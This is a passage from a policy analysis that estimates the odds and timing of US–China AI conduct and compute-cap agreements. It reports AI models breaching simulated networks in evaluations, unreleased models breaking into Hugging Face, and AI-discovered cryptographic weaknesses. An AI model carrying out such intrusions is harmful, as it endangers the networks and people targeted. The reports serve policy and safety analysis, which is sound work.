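| Both governments publish the text | 2 | 90% | 16% |

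The two governments would publish the text in August 2028, with a probability of about 16 percent. The second step takes longest because neither government has an obvious agency to lead it. Asia Society lists nine American agencies with some role in governing frontier AI and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions. China divides the work among at least as many ministries and security bodies.

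If the bargain over what China gets were certain to succeed, the overall probability of an agreement would rise from 16 to 30 percent, a larger increase than making any other single step certain would bring. An American offer that Beijing valued would therefore help more than a faster agreement on tests.

The schedule has 16 months to spare, enough for a short suspension, but four of the eight interruptions listed earlier lasted longer than that, all of them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Putting the rule into effect in both countries might take another ten months, until June 2029. If the chance of doing so were 60 percent, the overall probability would fall to 10 percent. The United States would need a new law or firm pressure on companies. Such action is quite possible, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain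 or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

A simpler agreement on conduct has much better odds. The two governments could skip the tests and the bargain if they only wanted to publish Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. On the same figures, the leaders' instructions and publication would take five months and have a 54 percent chance of success.

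### A timetable for a limits agreement

Now suppose the goal is a cap of 10²⁷ operations on any training run, with inspectors counting chips in both countries. These numbers are also illustrative and apply only if there is no major AI accident.

| Step | Months | Chance if earlier steps succeed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump decides to seek a cap | 12 | 15% | 15% |
| China agrees to negotiate one | 3 | 70% | 11% |
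| They agree on the ceiling and how to revise it | 12 | 50% | 5.3% |
| They agree on inspections | Same 12 | 60% | 3.2% |
| The next US president continues the talks | 3 | 60% | 1.9% |
| No dispute suspends the talks for too long | – | 80% | 1.5% |
| Both governments sign | 1 | 95% | 1.4% |

On this schedule, the two governments would sign in July 2029, five months before the deadline. Six of the eight earlier interruptions lasted longer than that. Even without an interruption, the schedule is optimistic, because it allows only a year to agree on the cap and inspections. Of the four agreements in the first table that set limits, only the Montreal Protocol took less time. A law to enforce the cap on American companies would probably come after 2029.

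Trump's decision matters most by far. If he were certain to decide in favor, the total probability of an agreement would rise from 1.4 to almost 10 percent. He could change his mind without fearing an AI takeover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so it could attract people who do not share the paper's main concern. A cap might appeal to Trump for similar reasons if AI job losses became a political problem for Republicans.

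On this schedule, Trump's successor would take office too late to start the process. Even if the next president decided on the first day in office to seek a cap, the remaining steps would take 16 months and end in May 2030. Trump would have to decide by the end of May 2028 for the two governments to sign by the end of 2029.

A serious scare would make several steps more likely to succeed. Suppose one came by the end of June 2027, Trump decided within a month, and the two governments signed in November 2028, before he left office. Suppose also that the scare raised the chance of Trump seeking a cap to 50 percent, of China agreeing to talks to 80 percent, of settling the ceiling to 60 percent, and of settling inspections to 65 percent. The chance of an agreement would then be about 12 percent, compared with 1.4 percent without a scare. If the chance of such a scare is 10 percent, the overall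 estimate is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1.4, or about 2.5 percent.

That is a quarter of the adjusted Metaculus forecast. Part of the difference arises because the two leaders could promise to limit frontier AI without agreeing on a numerical limit or inspections, and some forecasters may expect that to count. Multiplying many probabilities also magnifies small errors in each. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first six steps, and treating the signing as certain, would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.3 percent. The same changes would raise the conduct estimate from 16 to 32 percent. A reasonable range for the chance of any limits agreement by the end of 2029 is therefore about 2 to 10 percent, with a cap verified by inspections near the low end.

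## Weighing the cost of delay

If the United States and China agree on nothing further in 2027, the delay could do harm in three ways. An accident or attack could happen that an agreement would have prevented. One side could lose bargaining power, as Washington will if Huawei's chips improve on schedule. And some options could be lost permanently, because no later agreement can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

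When one side loses bargaining power, the other usually gains it, so the two governments will often disagree about when to settle. The other two harms of delay can affect everyone.

Harm counts against delay only if the agreement would have prevented it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the case. But a rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped the break-in, because the models were still inside the company. An incident channel would not have stopped it either, though it would have helped Washington explain the break-in if the victim had been Chinese.

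### How fast AI moved in 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

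Attacks are also getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so models went from breaching a weakly defended network to breaching a hardened one in about seven months. The conditions favored the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, negotiators would have trouble choosing a test that stayed useful. The illustrative timetable for a conduct agreement allowed nine months to name lead agencies and agree on tests, nearly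 twice as long as AISI needed to build a test that the models passed at the first attempt.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but will now finish in the first half of 2027. Because the two companies made their discoveries separately, a third developer could probably make them too.

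Some of the damage from such a discovery may be irreversible. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how. The companies have not disclosed whether the weaknesses affect encryption or only digital signatures. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching standards in 2027 will not protect messages already intercepted.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also suggest a faster pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a reduction that used to take a year takes about seven weeks.

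That rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the jump. On this reading, the jump came when the company fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it could not use before. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it measured loss on a small amount of text.

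METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI doing AI research (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

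*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation for Anthropic's speedup in late 2025. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, so their later speedup may be a delayed effect of the same technique. If so, progress would stay fast but not keep accelerating. If the cause is instead AI research done by AI, each generation of models could speed up work on the next.

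AISI's results are the best evidence here for deciding when to negotiate, because they measure a dangerous ability directly and hold regardless of what caused the progress. The argument about AI research matters mainly for an agreement on limits.

### When a dangerous ability becomes free to all

A dangerous ability is most useful to criminals once an open-weight model has it, because no company can then refuse their requests or close their accounts. Estimates differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, partly because the estimates measure different abilities.

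*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the general score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In hacking, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

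The table applies each lag to two abilities, completing The Last Ones and breaking into Zero Energy. A model first showed it could complete The Last Ones in April 2026. The table dates the ability to break into Zero Energy to November, although GPT-6 Astra may have had it earlier.

| Lag | Ability first shown in April 2026 becomes free | Ability first shown in November 2026 becomes free |
|---|---|---|
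| 93 days (general ability) | July 2026 | February 2027 |
| 4.4 months (length of task) | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 6–7 months (hacking) | October–November 2026 | May–June 2027 |

By every estimate, the April ability should already be freely available, before the two governments have taken the first step toward a conduct agreement. On the hacking estimate, the November ability would become freely available while officials were still choosing lead agencies and tests, a stage that ends in late 2027 under the earlier timetable.

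Under the same timetable, both governments would publish the text in August 2028 and put it into effect in June 2029. With open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones, the rule could keep an ability out of open-weight models only if closed models first showed it in about November 2028 or later. Each month of delay in the negotiation would make that date a month later.

These dates are approximate. The lags are based on scores across many tests, and an open-weight model can match an old score without matching every ability behind it. Kimi K3, for example, fell well short of completing a simulated network attack in July's joint British and American test. Raschka also measures the lag from when the public can use a closed model, whereas Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected organizations in April. A developer's private models may have an ability for months before the public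 can use it, so the lag from first discovery is probably longer than 93 days.

A rule that stopped only Chinese companies from publishing their best weights would delay free access to new abilities by only about three months if Amazon kept publishing its own. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

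### The United States

The US lead has grown since the summer in index points but has barely changed in days. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights in November, and 93 days behind a month later. Both measures can be right, because the same number of days amounts to a larger gap in index points when the best models are improving faster.

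Mozilla's figures suggest that the lead could disappear. It estimated in September that the length of the tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, whose tasks were 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after

log₂ 1.74 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 0.80 / 0.075 ≈ 11 months.

Mozilla, which made this calculation, promotes open software, and the American releases in November have probably made its figures out of date. An American president who trusts the calculation should bargain in 2027, but one who expects automated AI research to widen the lead has a reason to wait for better terms. Because the evidence is so divided, a shrinking lead in models is a weak reason for Washington to hurry, although its leverage from chips is more clearly declining.

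The risk of attack is a better reason. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a thousand attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000. OpenAI can block customers who try this, but nobody can block a criminal who runs a downloaded model on private machines. The Center for American Progress points out that the Trump administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new models, so they face fewer U.S. restrictions than American models.

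The Chinese government is a separate danger. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The firm sells cyber services to governments, so its warnings need support from other sources. A conduct agreement on open weights would mainly protect Americans from other attackers and do little about Chinese state hackers, who could keep using unpublished models.

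### China

Delay would hurt Beijing soonest in its access to chips. Beijing can still bargain over the November rule on rented computing power, but if it waits for the next administration, Congress may by then have written similar controls into law, and the president may no longer be able to offer to ease them.

China could also fall further behind. Suppose American companies now progress at twice their old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, while Chinese companies stay at the old pace. A gap of eight months' progress at the old pace would grow to 20 months' worth by December 2027 and 44 by December 2029. This is close to a worst case for Beijing, because Chinese companies also use AI in their research and train on the output of American models, so they would probably speed up too. Raschka's figures show no sign so far of the gap widening like this.

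An accident at an American company could hurt China whether or not the gap grows. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about its own AI companies, which it thinks it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. The Center infers this from the party's interest in staying in power and cites no Chinese document that says so. But the danger is real, and China might not be warned of it. When the two American companies found the weaknesses in cryptography, they reported them to the US government, and no published rule requires the government to pass such warnings on to China.

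Telling China would have been risky for the United States, because Chinese intelligence could have used the details before American systems were ready. An agreement could address this risk by requiring each side to tell the other which systems to replace and by when, but not how to attack them.

China also risks losing influence over the rules. American companies have begun comparing measures of capability, and Pachocki hopes that OpenAI's data will help build a shared scientific basis for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Sam Altman says that American laboratories agreed under "White House Accords" to develop safety standards. If those standards are in place by 2028, Chinese negotiators may have to accept or reject definitions they did not help write. China has its own forum in WAICO, but that gives it no say over how American companies test their models.

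### Other countries

Britain tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but most governments have no such access. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warned that companies would keep their most advanced systems private, leaving other governments, including American allies, unable to judge how close the leaders were to AGI. Governments without early access are exposed to the same attacks as the United States and China but are less able to prepare for them.

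Taiwan has the most to lose. According to the essay, Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made there. A communication agreement could make it less likely that Beijing would believe this mistakenly. If American companies really were close, only limits or some other assurance would address Beijing's fear.

The essay also puts the cost of disruption from American chip controls at hundreds of billions of dollars, spread across companies such as Nvidia, the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. It does not show how it calculated this. An AI agreement would not recover the full amount either, since the United States could keep its controls after signing. The figure is better evidence of what the chip dispute costs other countries than of what delaying a safety agreement costs them.

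Some countries benefit from the lack of an agreement because developers can publish models freely. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones. A rule about frontier models need not cover these small or specialized models, but a sweeping limit on open weights would hurt their users more than anyone in Washington.

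### The case for waiting

Waiting will do little to improve inspectors' tools unless governments fund and order them, as the slow progress on secure devices since 2024 shows. A two-year delay could make a cap possible if it produced tested equipment, but otherwise negotiators would face the same problem with more chips to count.

Waiting could also make the risks clearer. By the end of 2027, Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models should show whether progress is still accelerating or whether gw and nostalgebraist were right about a single jump. But better evidence is not guaranteed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of public models, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

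An early agreement could lock in bad terms, such as the limit on pretraining loss that Kaplan criticized. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* for paying at least as much attention to AI's share of the work on new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Neither government has a settled way to measure these things. This is a good reason not to sign a numerical cap next month, though requiring regular revision would reduce the risk of being stuck with bad terms.

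Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. The Cairo Review criticizes American policymakers for concentrating on hypothetical dangers and almost never acknowledging what advanced AI could do for health care, climate science and green technology. The Center for American Progress considers delay the greater risk but does not estimate how much harm it would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median answers imply a 16 to 18 percent chance of a major AI disaster by 2031. Spread over about five years, that is roughly 0.3 percent a month. If a conduct agreement prevented one such event in ten, and each did $100 billion in damage, a month's delay would lead to an average of $30 million in additional damage. Testing models before release would probably cost less than that.

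A halt is far more expensive. If it halved the same risk, it would save an average of $150 million a month. But it would cost four American companies about $2.7 billion if they had to wait an extra month for a 5 percent annual return on the $650 billion they planned to spend in 2026. The halt would break even only if the average disaster did about $1.8 trillion in damage.

Existing models would still earn money during a halt, which lowers its cost, while the delay to new medicines would raise it. Whether a halt is worth the cost depends mostly on how bad the worst outcomes could be and how likely they are. On these figures, a halt is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that AI kills most people, but not if AI disasters would resemble large industrial accidents.

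### Which agreements can wait

The two governments have almost no reason to delay a communication agreement. Rules for the incident channel don't require inspectors or slow companies down, and they are easy to revise. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese company before the rules are finished, Washington will have no agreed way to explain what happened.

The harm from delay varies more among conduct agreements. A promise about human control of military decisions will not be much harder to make in 2028, although an accident could happen before then. A rule on publishing dangerous model weights loses value with each month of delay, because published weights cannot be recalled. The objection about bad terms is reasonable here too, since a test can become obsolete within months. The two governments could address it by writing into the agreement who chooses the tests and how often to change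 them, instead of the tests themselves.

Either country could take some safety measures without waiting for the other. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer.

The case against signing now is stronger for a limits agreement. Neither government can yet verify compliance with a cap strict enough to matter, and a badly chosen measure could push developers toward riskier methods. Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is to a unilateral pause, and an agreement that both sides could verify would remove it.

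Delay could still do serious harm if METR is right about AI research. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In the illustrative timetable for a cap, the two governments would sign about a year and a half later, in July 2029. Todd's extrapolation could easily be wrong, but if the governments wait to find out before they start building inspection equipment, they will have no way to verify a cap when they want one.
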